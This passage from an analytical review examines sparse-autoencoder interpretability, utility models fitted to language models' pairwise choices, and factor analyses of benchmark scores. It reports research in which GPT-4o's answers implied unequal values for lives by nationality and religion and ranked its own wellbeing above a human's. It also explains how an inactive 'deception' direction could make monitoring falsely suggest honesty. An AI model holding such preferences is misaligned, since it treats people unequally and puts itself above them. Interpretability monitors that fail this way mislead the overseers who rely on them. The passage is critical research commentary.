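| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the designs is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but a direction at that limit can still have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction. The comparison still shows that high scores on these tests don't establish that an autoencoder has found the network's features.

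Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four popular autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. An autoencoder can find the true features in favourable conditions, but researchers can't tell from a good reconstruction whether it has.

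In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) think the problem is that researchers kept adding tests without first deciding what a good set of features is for. They also object to averaging scores equally over all directions, because a few account for a disproportionate share of the activity. In autoencoders with thousands of directions, the ten most frequently active supplied a median of 7.8% of the total weight. The directions that contributed most were generally harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another, so the average score can be high even when the most important descriptions are poor.

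### Curved concepts and yellow shovels

Structures like the time-of-day circle also appear in real models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, put different days, colours, ages and temperatures into fixed sentences and recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations. They plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Days of the week formed a loop, and colours formed a curved surface on which hue ran in a circle. They call such curved structures manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output also changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

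Bhalla and colleagues examined how five autoencoder designs represented these shapes. The autoencoders spread each manifold over many overlapping directions, each active for only part of it, whereas ideally a small fixed group of directions would cover the whole manifold. In the manifold for calendar years, some directions were active for every tenth year, marking the last digit, while others marked the decade. A researcher who looked at one direction at a time would see a detector for particular years and might never notice that the years formed a curve.

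On this account, much of the instability between seeds is harmless, because many tilings of the same surface are equally good. Bhalla and colleagues also developed a method that groups directions by how they switch on and off together. It recovered known manifolds for temperature and colour, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific writing. They regard the method as a workaround, because the grouping can go wrong when a direction belongs to several manifolds.

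If an activation is a sum of features, the activation for "yellow shovel" should contain every direction active for "shovel", plus yellow. Using 200 series of phrases, Bolik and colleagues compared the full set of directions active at a noun with the set active at the same noun after one to five adjectives. Typically 20–60% of the noun's original directions switched off, and more switched off as they added adjectives.

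TopK autoencoders are bound to fail this test, because a new direction can become active only by displacing another. Other designs also failed, although large enough ones passed on artificial data built from features that do combine by addition. In the middle layers, up to about 60% of the lost directions had been active in an earlier layer, so the network may already have used the information and dropped it. It may also represent "yellow shovel" partly as a concept of its own. In either case, the active directions are not simply a list of the described object's properties.

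### Directions that steer and directions that never fire

The most direct evidence that a feature matters comes from changing it. In 2024 Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models and turned it up to make a chatbot that worked the bridge into its answers. This shows that the direction influences behaviour in the expected way, as the laser experiments showed for dopamine.

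Steering with a direction supports the claim that the direction carries a particular meaning, but it doesn't show that the direction is one of the network's own units, because many nearby directions might carry that meaning too. In the example of the circle, pushing an activation towards 45° would make the network act as if it were nearer 3 a.m., even though 45° has no special status. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, an autoencoder with random parts was about as good at targeted edits as a fully trained one.

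A direction can also match a real feature and still fail to detect it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a tiny network that had to store 32 features in eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained autoencoders on it and found that each of the 22 features had a closely matching learned direction. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of these directions were never active when their feature was present, compared with two in a well-trained one.

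Some of these failures came from the geometry of superposition. When two features point in opposite directions, the usual measure of similarity ignores sign and matches a single learned direction to both. But the encoder never outputs negative values, so it responds to one feature and stays at zero for the other. A researcher could still steer the missed feature by pushing the activation backwards along that direction, but monitoring the encoder's output would not reveal when that feature was active.

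Bal looked for 83 concepts in a published autoencoder for GPT-2 and found good matches for seven, one of which was inactive in this way. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models. Even a rare failure matters for safety, though, because if a direction for deception is inactive, developers might take that as a sign that the model is honest.

### Known and unknown concepts

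If autoencoders found a network's true features, they should help with practical tasks that depend on those features. In early 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player or whether a tweet was happy. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that classifiers using the autoencoder's weights did no better than classifiers using the original activations, even when examples were scarce or the labels contained errors.

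Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected the concepts better. Asking for a concept in the prompt or training the model further on examples also steered the model towards it better than the autoencoder did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had its own negative results, announced in 2025 that it would give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

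Peng and colleagues think these tasks were the wrong ones. In each, the researcher already knew which concept to look for and could train a detector for it directly. An autoencoder is also at a disadvantage because its reconstruction loses some of the information in the activation. They argue that autoencoders are good for suggesting concepts the researcher had not thought of. They cite studies that used autoencoders to find concepts that predict how many people will click on a headline or which party a member of Congress belongs to. They also note that some newer methods have done better on known concepts.

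This defence is convincing for headlines, because a researcher can test a suggested concept on new headlines whether or not any network stores it as a unit. It is less convincing for questions about the network itself. Peng and colleagues also cite Anthropic's research on which concepts a model uses to write a poem or add two numbers. There, an autoencoder or a similar tool can suggest a hypothesis, but researchers still have to show by experiment that the network works that way. A different seed might have led to a different hypothesis.

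### Where the list of features came from

The order of events does not fit Gigerenzer's account of discovery very well. Researchers were doing arithmetic with the directions of word representations by 2013, and Elhage and colleagues described superposition in 2022. Sparse autoencoders became popular for language models mostly through work published in 2023. Bhalla and colleagues say that the linear representation hypothesis guided the design of the autoencoders, so the theory seems to have shaped the tool. But sparse coding is much older than both the theory and the autoencoders, and Elhage and colleagues linked superposition to the mathematics of recovering sparse signals, so an older tool may have helped to suggest the theory.

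Researchers who browse lists of features every day get used to thinking in them, which may have made it easier to believe that a network contains such a list. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. But some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who know the tool well. Belrose, for example, wrote the software that Paulo and Belrose used to test different random seeds.

The theory and the tool have almost the same structure, with the decoder's columns as features and the weights the encoder assigns them as their strengths. Because researchers designed the autoencoder to fit the theory, this resemblance is little evidence that they took the theory from the tool. But the hypotheses do not imply that features form a list of a particular length, or that each one deserves a short label. Those ideas come more from the autoencoder and from how people read its output. Leask and colleagues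 and Bolik and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the theory's features.

The theory has also changed what data researchers collect. They now gather passages for each direction, generate descriptions and score them. This could have become circular, with any direction that has a good description counting as a feature and each new feature counting as evidence for the theory. Heap and colleagues avoided this circularity by running the same procedure on untrained networks.

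Sparsity is the clearest inherited assumption. There is reason to expect it in networks because most concepts are absent from most texts, but Zhang and Wang want it because people can't follow an explanation with a thousand parts. Their reason resembles the programmers' rule about isolating subroutines. A network doesn't have to be readable, so the number of parts in a convenient explanation may differ from the number the network uses.

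The independent evidence is much stronger for regions and shapes than for individual directions. Bhalla and colleagues found the loop of weekdays without an autoencoder and changed the model's behaviour by moving along it, although they had chosen the concept and the sentences in advance. In GPT-2, the directions that carry most of the information also reappear in autoencoders trained from nearly every seed, which is some evidence that the choice is not arbitrary. To test the features of a larger model, researchers could train two autoencoders from different seeds, make one change to the network's activations and use each autoencoder's feature descriptions to predict the effect. If the predictions agree and prove correct, the two lists of features probably describe the same thing in different terms. If the predictions conflict, at least one list misdescribes the network, even if its labels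 look sensible.

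## Pairwise choice models as a theory of AI values

Researchers who can't read a language model's goals from its activations can still ask it which of two outcomes it would prefer. After asking many such questions, they can fit a utility model, which assigns a number to each outcome so as to predict the answers. Some researchers treat these numbers as measurements of what the language model values. The mathematics is almost a century old and comes from research on human judgement.

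### Thurstone's comparisons

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical scale, such as how serious people think a crime is. He had people compare two items at a time. In his model, each item makes an impression that varies from moment to moment, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and people pick the item that makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions vary independently, the probability of picking A over B is

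P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below x.

Suppose μA is 2, μB is 1, σA is 0.6 and σB is 0.8. The square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. If both standard deviations were twice as large, the probability would be Φ(0.5), or about 69%. In practice, researchers count how often people pick A, then look for the values of μ and σ that best reproduce those counts.

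The model does not fit every set of choices. If someone usually picks A over B and B over C, then μA must be higher than μB and μB higher than μC, so the model predicts that they will usually pick A over C. If they usually pick C over A instead, no values of μ will fit their choices.

Thurstone's mathematics was close to that of signal detection theory, but he never described the mind as doing statistics. This fits Gigerenzer's account, because Thurstone wrote before psychologists had adopted statistical tests. His case shows that a researcher can use a formula to describe choices without treating it as a theory of how the chooser's mind works.

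### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied Thurstone's model to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". There were 124,750 possible pairs, too many to test, so an algorithm chose the ones that seemed most informative. They asked about each chosen pair in both orders, usually ten times in each order.

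Larger models had firmer and more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as language models get larger. They tested two of the models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, by translating the questions into other languages, adding typing errors and changing the option labels. The rankings stayed much the same.

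They also tested whether the utilities follow the expected utility rule when outcomes are uncertain. If $100 has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of 0, an agent that maximises expected utility should give a 50% chance of $100 a utility of 1. The more capable the model, the closer its utilities came to this rule. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because a ranking of guaranteed outcomes does not determine how far apart their utilities are. Thurstone's model infers the distances from how much the choices vary, and the method does not ensure that these distances will also predict the value of a gamble.

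Other questions were open-ended, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues took this as evidence that the models use their utilities to make decisions, though the choices were hypothetical.

### Always answering "A"

Some language models tend to pick whichever option comes first. To cancel this out, Mazeika and colleagues averaged the answers over both orders. The table shows how often three imaginary models would choose x over y.

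| How the model answers | x is option A | x is option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |

After averaging over both orders of the options, a model that always answers "A" looks exactly like one that is indifferent and picks at random. A model that slightly prefers x but has a stronger bias toward the first option will also answer "A" in both orders, so its 50% average hides the preference.

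In their defence, Mazeika and colleagues argue that when models have to choose between options they are indifferent to, they express this by giving the same letter whichever order the options come in. They asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and $3,000, and it answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. So the model answered "A" in both orders only when the two options were close in value. They also found that averaging over both orders made the utility model much better at predicting choices it had not been fitted to.

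The car example is persuasive, but the better fit is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems. Thurstone's formula has no term for position, so removing the effect of position should improve the fit whether that effect comes from indifference or habit. A stricter test would use sums just above $3,000. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should prefer $3,100. If it kept answering "A" as the sum rose by several hundred dollars, position would be overriding a preference.

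### Ten lives for one

The most widely discussed results were exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare different numbers of lives saved in different countries, then fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b.

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for each country. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for one of them, one life in that country has the same utility as e^2.3, or about 10, lives in the other. By this calculation, GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. Its answers also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

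Exchange rates are sensitive to small errors because they depend exponentially on the utilities. If the difference in b were 1.8 instead of 2.3, the rate would be about 6, and if it were 2.8, the rate would be about 16.

A critic who reran the published code thought the models might not be making the trade that these numbers suggest. In the original wording, each option says that some people are saved from a terminal illness, but not that the people in the other option die. A model could be choosing which piece of news it would rather hear. The critic rewrote the options so that each one also said who would die, and the exchange rates for GPT-4o shrank:

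| Exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

Mazeika replied that the team had meant to ask about the state of the world that a piece of news implies, and that the new wording describes different states. But Mazeika agreed that the models have no single utility function, and reported that exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering. On this view, quick and reasoned answers both reflect values, like a person's first reaction and considered opinion.

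The comparison is fair, because people do change their minds on reflection. But it is hard to reconcile with the statement that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody should predict that GPT-4o would make that trade in a real emergency, where it would have more information, probably more time to reason, and a clear statement of who would die. The order of the groups is more robust than the rates, since Japanese lives still ranked above American ones in the critic's version of the experiment.

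### Asking in other ways

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to make similar choices between two options while writing texts such as a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video diary script. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the order within a category often changed. Exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47, so a rate of 2 in one setting could typically be about 5, or about 0.8, in another.

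The models also compared 15 countries. On matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", all five models leaned more towards poorer countries than their average when writing a video script, and more towards richer ones when they had no writing task. Paraphrasing the question or changing how randomly the model picks its words had much less effect. These shifts don't prove that the models have no preferences of their own, because a model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what a Reddit user would say, as a novelist can write opinions they don't share. But asking the question without a writing task is also a setting, and it is unclear why the answers given there should count as the model's real values.

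In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from "Utility Engineering", wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with the same 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

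On average, the models passed 59.5% of these comparisons, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. They could tell which version was better, picking it about 97% of the time when they saw two versions side by side. The test is deliberately harsh, so a model that chooses the seven versions 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90% of the time fails because of the drop from 50 to 48. Most of the curves rose overall, so the models responded to the improvements but did not keep all seven versions in order.

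The results also cast doubt on the idea that coherence grows with scale. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, the middle size did best:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, so size may no longer be a good guide to what a model has learned. Reasoning helped all three sizes, though it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Models did best on protecting lives and species, and worst on religion and personal freedom, about which people disagree. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing contradictions in what people have written.

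Some developers ask language models for numbers instead of choices, so that an AI assistant can act on a person's preferences. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $300 for one flight and $360 for another. If the two flights cost the same, the second should remain the better deal until its price rises by $60. If the model answers $90 when asked directly for this amount, no single set of values can explain all three answers.

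Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, put such questions about flights, apartments and hotels to six models. Every model was more inconsistent than chance would explain. Even the best-fitting values differed from the answers by 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9–44.9% for hotels. In up to an eighth of the comparisons, the two ways of asking clearly favoured opposite offers. These are judgements about what someone else wants, so they are weak evidence about a model's own values. People also give inconsistent prices, and nobody has yet put the same questions to people for comparison.

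### Preferences as incentives

If a model wants the outcomes it ranks highly, it should be willing to act to bring them about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured seven models' preferences about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so by this measure the preferences were very consistent.

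They then asked the same models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in another it came from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the pairs of entries without knowing which version had produced each entry.

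The judges preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better when given a reason, however:

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the former |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome vs low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to do well vs no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer vs "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs no outcome | 40.5% |

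The last row shows that the models took some account of what the sponsor would fund. They wrote worse when winning would pay for something harmful, probably because developers had trained them not to help with such things. Whether the sponsor would fund a high- or low-ranked outcome had no comparable effect.

A defender of the utilities could say that a conscientious translator does the same work whichever charity gets the prize. Language models' training to help the user could similarly outweigh a preference about who gets the money. That preference might still affect other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted the advice they gave on donations and which requests they refused. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the rankings influence some behaviour, but it does mean developers can't assume that an outcome a language model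 ranks highly will motivate it, even when a utility model predicts its choices almost perfectly.

### A measurable attitude to risk

The best case for stable preferences comes from a narrower experiment. In July 2026, Buchanan and Foster, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, reported on twelve models that had chosen between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return r and a standard deviation s, both in per cent, and the model answered with a single letter. They assumed that a portfolio's utility is

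V = r − β(s² + r²),

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk.

All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. That difference can change which portfolio a model prefers. If one portfolio has a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 30%, their utilities at a β of 0.003 are about 5.6 and 8.9, so the model would prefer the riskier one. At 0.011 they are about 4.5 and 0.5, so it would prefer the safer one. Two customers who asked different companies' models for advice could end up with quite different investments.

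The models never preferred a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk. Eleven of the twelve models ranked sets of three portfolios consistently at least 95% of the time. But when both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one label, which supports the view of Mazeika and colleagues that indifferent models choose by position. Adding a third portfolio worse than both originals also changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original two, although it should have made no difference.

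Buchanan and Foster then trained one copy of a small Llama model to have a β of 0.0001 and another to have a β of 0.0045. From choices the models had not seen in training, their method estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456. This was a useful check on the instrument because they already knew what β was meant to be, but it was an easy one because they used the same formula to train and measure the models.

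Buchanan and Foster justify the method with a mathematical equivalence. A language model gives each possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities, using the same formula as the policy that chose between left and right. Economists use this formula to model a person who adds random noise to the utility of each option and picks the option with the highest total. The noise has a slightly different distribution from the noise in Thurstone's model, but the idea is the same. Buchanan and Foster therefore read the scores as utilities.

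The equivalence holds for every word a language model produces, including words that have nothing to do with preference. When someone asks for the capital of France, "Paris" has a higher score than "Lyon", but the higher score isn't a preference for Paris being the capital. Within one prompt, a utility model of this kind fits any set of scores. For this reason, Buchanan and Foster compare answers across prompts. Their evidence for preferences is that the scores vary regularly with risk and return.

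### Predicting, fitting and wanting

When people say a language model has values, they may mean that its choices are predictable, that a utility model fits those choices, or that the language model acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Much of the disagreement about "Utility Engineering" comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

A utility model would perfectly fit a program that always picks the outcome whose description comes first in the alphabet, because the program's choices are predictable and never form a cycle. But the program doesn't value anything. Language models aren't doing this, since their rankings hold when the descriptions are translated, but they could be reporting which outcome most writers would call better. A larger model would do this more accurately, and models trained on similar text would give similar answers, as Mazeika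 and colleagues found. A model that can predict what people value could give sensible answers even about gambles without wanting any of the outcomes.

There is good evidence that AI models' choices are predictable and that a utility model fits them well, at least while the wording and setting stay the same. Each new setting may need different utility values, and the utility gaps between outcomes are much less stable than their order. The evidence that AI models act on their rankings is limited and mixed. For developers worried about what an AI system will do, this is the most important claim, but a questionnaire can't establish whether it is true.

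### Where the utilities came from

Thurstone's model and its successors were standard tools in psychology and economics long before anyone applied them to language models. Alignment researchers also knew the idea from training, where developers commonly fit a model to people's choices between pairs of answers and use it to supply rewards. This familiarity may have made it easier to accept that a language model has utilities. But the theory that advanced AI would maximise a utility function was already common in alignment, so pairwise choice models gave researchers a way to quantify the general idea rather than inspiring it.

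The theory in "Utility Engineering" closely matches the choice model used to measure preferences. "Utility Engineering" treats the model's mean μ for an outcome as how much the AI system values that outcome, and the accuracy of the model's fit as the coherence of the system's values. Training can't explain this match, because choice models are measuring tools. The network does contain a formula that turns scores into probabilities, but those scores are for words, while the theory needs utilities for states of the world.

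Thurstone's model also assumes that each item has one average value and treats departures from it as noise, as Quetelet did with people. But when a language model answers differently in a news article and a school essay, the difference may be systematic and worth explaining. Averaging over the order in which two options appear also discards a real regularity in how the model answers. Because researchers accept only "A" or "B", they can't record that a model has no preference or rejects the question.

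Forced choices have given researchers a lot of new data; Trhlik and colleagues alone collected more than 1.2 million decisions. But fitting utilities to more forced choices would not, by itself, seriously test the theory. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by judging the models' work, without relying on the utility model.

Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple predictor to estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activations as it processed that outcome alone. For larger models, this predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, so the network does compute something related to the ranking even when it has no choice to make. But they trained the predictor on the same forced choices, and it could be picking up information that plays no part in the network's decisions. They could test this by altering the activations for a low-ranked outcome to resemble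 those for a high-ranked one, then checking whether the model changes what it does as well as which letter it picks.

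## Benchmark scores as a theory of general capability

AI researchers combine a model's scores on dozens of benchmarks into one number, which they often call its general capability, much as a utility model turns thousands of choices into one number for each outcome. Whether anything in the AI model corresponds to that number matters for alignment. If one ability explains all the scores, developers could forecast dangerous abilities from ordinary test results, but they will struggle to build a system that excels at medicine and can't help anyone design a pathogen. If many separate abilities explain the scores, developers may be able to leave some out, but they will have to test for each dangerous one.

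Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence for more than a century.

### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in different subjects with how finely they could distinguish musical pitches and other sensations. Children who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. Spearman proposed that every score depends partly on a general intelligence, which he called g, and partly on something specific to the test:

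score on test i = aᵢ × g + sᵢ.

The number aᵢ, called a loading, measures how strongly the test depends on g. If the specific parts are unrelated and the scores are in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.54. Spearman's correlations roughly followed this pattern, and he took that as evidence for g. His method grew into factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many scores using a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called latent factors.

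### Thomson's dice

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another English psychologist, produced the same pattern by throwing dice. He imagined a mind with no general intelligence and many independent processes, where each test draws on some of them.

Suppose there are N processes, each with a variance of 1, and each test score is the sum of a random half of them. The variance of a score is then N/2. Any two tests have about a quarter of the processes in common, so their covariance is about N/4 and their correlation is about

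(N/4) / (N/2) = 0.5.

With ten such tests, the first principal component, the direction along which the scores vary most, would have a share of the variance equal to

(1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 55%,

while each of the other nine components would have only 5%. Factor analysis gives an even more striking result. It sets aside the variance specific to each test, and a single factor then accounts for all the rest. Yet only about one process in a thousand contributes to all ten tests, and it does so by chance.

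The result also holds for proportions other than half. If two tests draw on proportions p and q of the processes, they correlate at √p × √q, which is Spearman's product with the square roots as loadings. A high loading could therefore mean that a test depends heavily on g or that it draws on a large share of the processes. Thomson had shown that Spearman's correlations couldn't establish that g exists, though he had not shown that it doesn't.

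### Small and large models

When researchers applied these methods to language models in 2023 and 2024, they found the same positive correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes three of these studies. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found separate factors for language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac used scores from 591 models and tried to group the tests by human abilities such as fluid reasoning, but the data didn't fit. They settled on a factor common to every test, which accounted for 66% of the variance, and named it "Artificial General Ability" in reference to g. Ruan and colleagues found that one principal component captured about 80% of the variance among 77 models.

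Some of this agreement could come from mixing small and large models. In a group of children aged four to sixteen, vocabulary would correlate with running speed, because older children do better at both. Kearns suspected that the general factors were measuring size, and examined 4,395 models' scores on 19 kinds of puzzle, from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The scores correlated at 0.64 on average, and one factor accounted for 72% of the variance they shared. After Kearns subtracted the effect of each model's size, the average correlation fell to 0.48, so size explains only part of the agreement.

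Kearns also built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The dominant factor then split in two, which Kearns took as a sign that it had been an illusion created by size. But the curve split the factor without any help from size:

| What the analysis allowed for | Largest factor | Second-largest factor |
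|---|---|---|
| Neither the curve nor size | 72% | 16% |
| The curve | 41% | 37% |
| The curve and size | 41% | 36% |

So the number of large factors depends on how the researcher transforms the scores. Even if the general factor had correlated perfectly with network size, it could still have been real, since larger networks might have more general ability, just as older children reason better. On average, Kearns's model predicted scores on a hidden task slightly better than Ruan's method did, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64).

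### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known single scale for AI models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the Epoch Capabilities Index lists 41 benchmarks as its source. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

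score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 therefore has an expected score of about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

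Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. The formula doesn't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It put Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 161 (interval 158 to 169). *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gave Fable 5's successor, Claude Fable 5.2, a record 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

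Epoch AI's *FAQ* likens the index to an IQ test and describes it as capturing "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". The formula allows each model only one C, so it would produce a single number per model even if the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities. But the index would then predict the actual scores badly, and it predicts them well.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar result from a principal component analysis of the index's data. The first component captures about half the variance, and every benchmark contributes to it positively. That share is close to the 55% in Thomson's example, where there was no general ability.

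The Epoch essay describes two worlds that could produce such data, and benchmark scores would look much the same in both. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

The contingent world is even less favourable to a general ability than Thomson's theory. In Thomson's theory, tests correlate because they draw on some of the same processes. In the contingent world, two skills could share nothing inside the network and still correlate, because having more money and starting later helps companies improve both.

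The evidence is mixed. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, which fits the contingent world. Early language models learned only to predict text, yet they soon beat specialised programs at many language tasks. This supports the deep world, but the text contained examples of most of those tasks, so the models may have learned many separate skills.

The second component in Epoch AI's data separates models that are good at using computers but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics from those with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were at the computer-use end and OpenAI's were at the other. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer use, and this apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. The component was only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence for the contingent world.

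### What the labels mean

Even if models have several abilities, these may not be the ones benchmarks are named after. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how benchmark designers justify their labels. They searched 46,114 conference papers, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models. About 78% of these papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Only 53% presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

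Many designers also chose questions because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, which uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on it is weak evidence of how well a model would handle awkward numbers. The review shows that designers often failed to justify their labels, but it doesn't show that the labels are wrong.

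Researchers can check whether a benchmark's label is wrong by comparing it with other benchmarks. If two tests both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly and correlate more strongly with each other than with a test of knowledge. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so the categories made only a modest difference.

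In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a larger scale, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Correlations between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were about as strong as correlations within each group. They also checked whether separate ability scores for two benchmarks predicted a model's answers better than a single score for both. Separate scores helped no more for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests.

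Their method can find a real distinction. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks test whether it answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. Models that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second, and separate scores were more useful for this pair than for any other.

Psychologists have long known that a test's format can affect results as much as the property it is meant to measure. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended measuring several properties by several methods each, to see whether scores agree more between tests of the same property or between tests that use the same method. Desai and colleagues found that format was a better predictor than property of which benchmarks agreed. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with refusal tests that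 used free-form answers. Benchmarks graded by a language model formed their own group. Part of what looks like an ability may therefore be skill at a type of test, or at giving answers that a type of grader scores highly.

### Safety scores that track capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. According to Desai and colleagues, the paper found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score.

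The 2026 study supports this for some kinds of safety. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Some of the correlations with capability were negative, so more capable models can score lower on safety.

Scores on BBQ, a bias benchmark, can reflect reasoning ability as well as bias. In one example, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly about the passage. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks.

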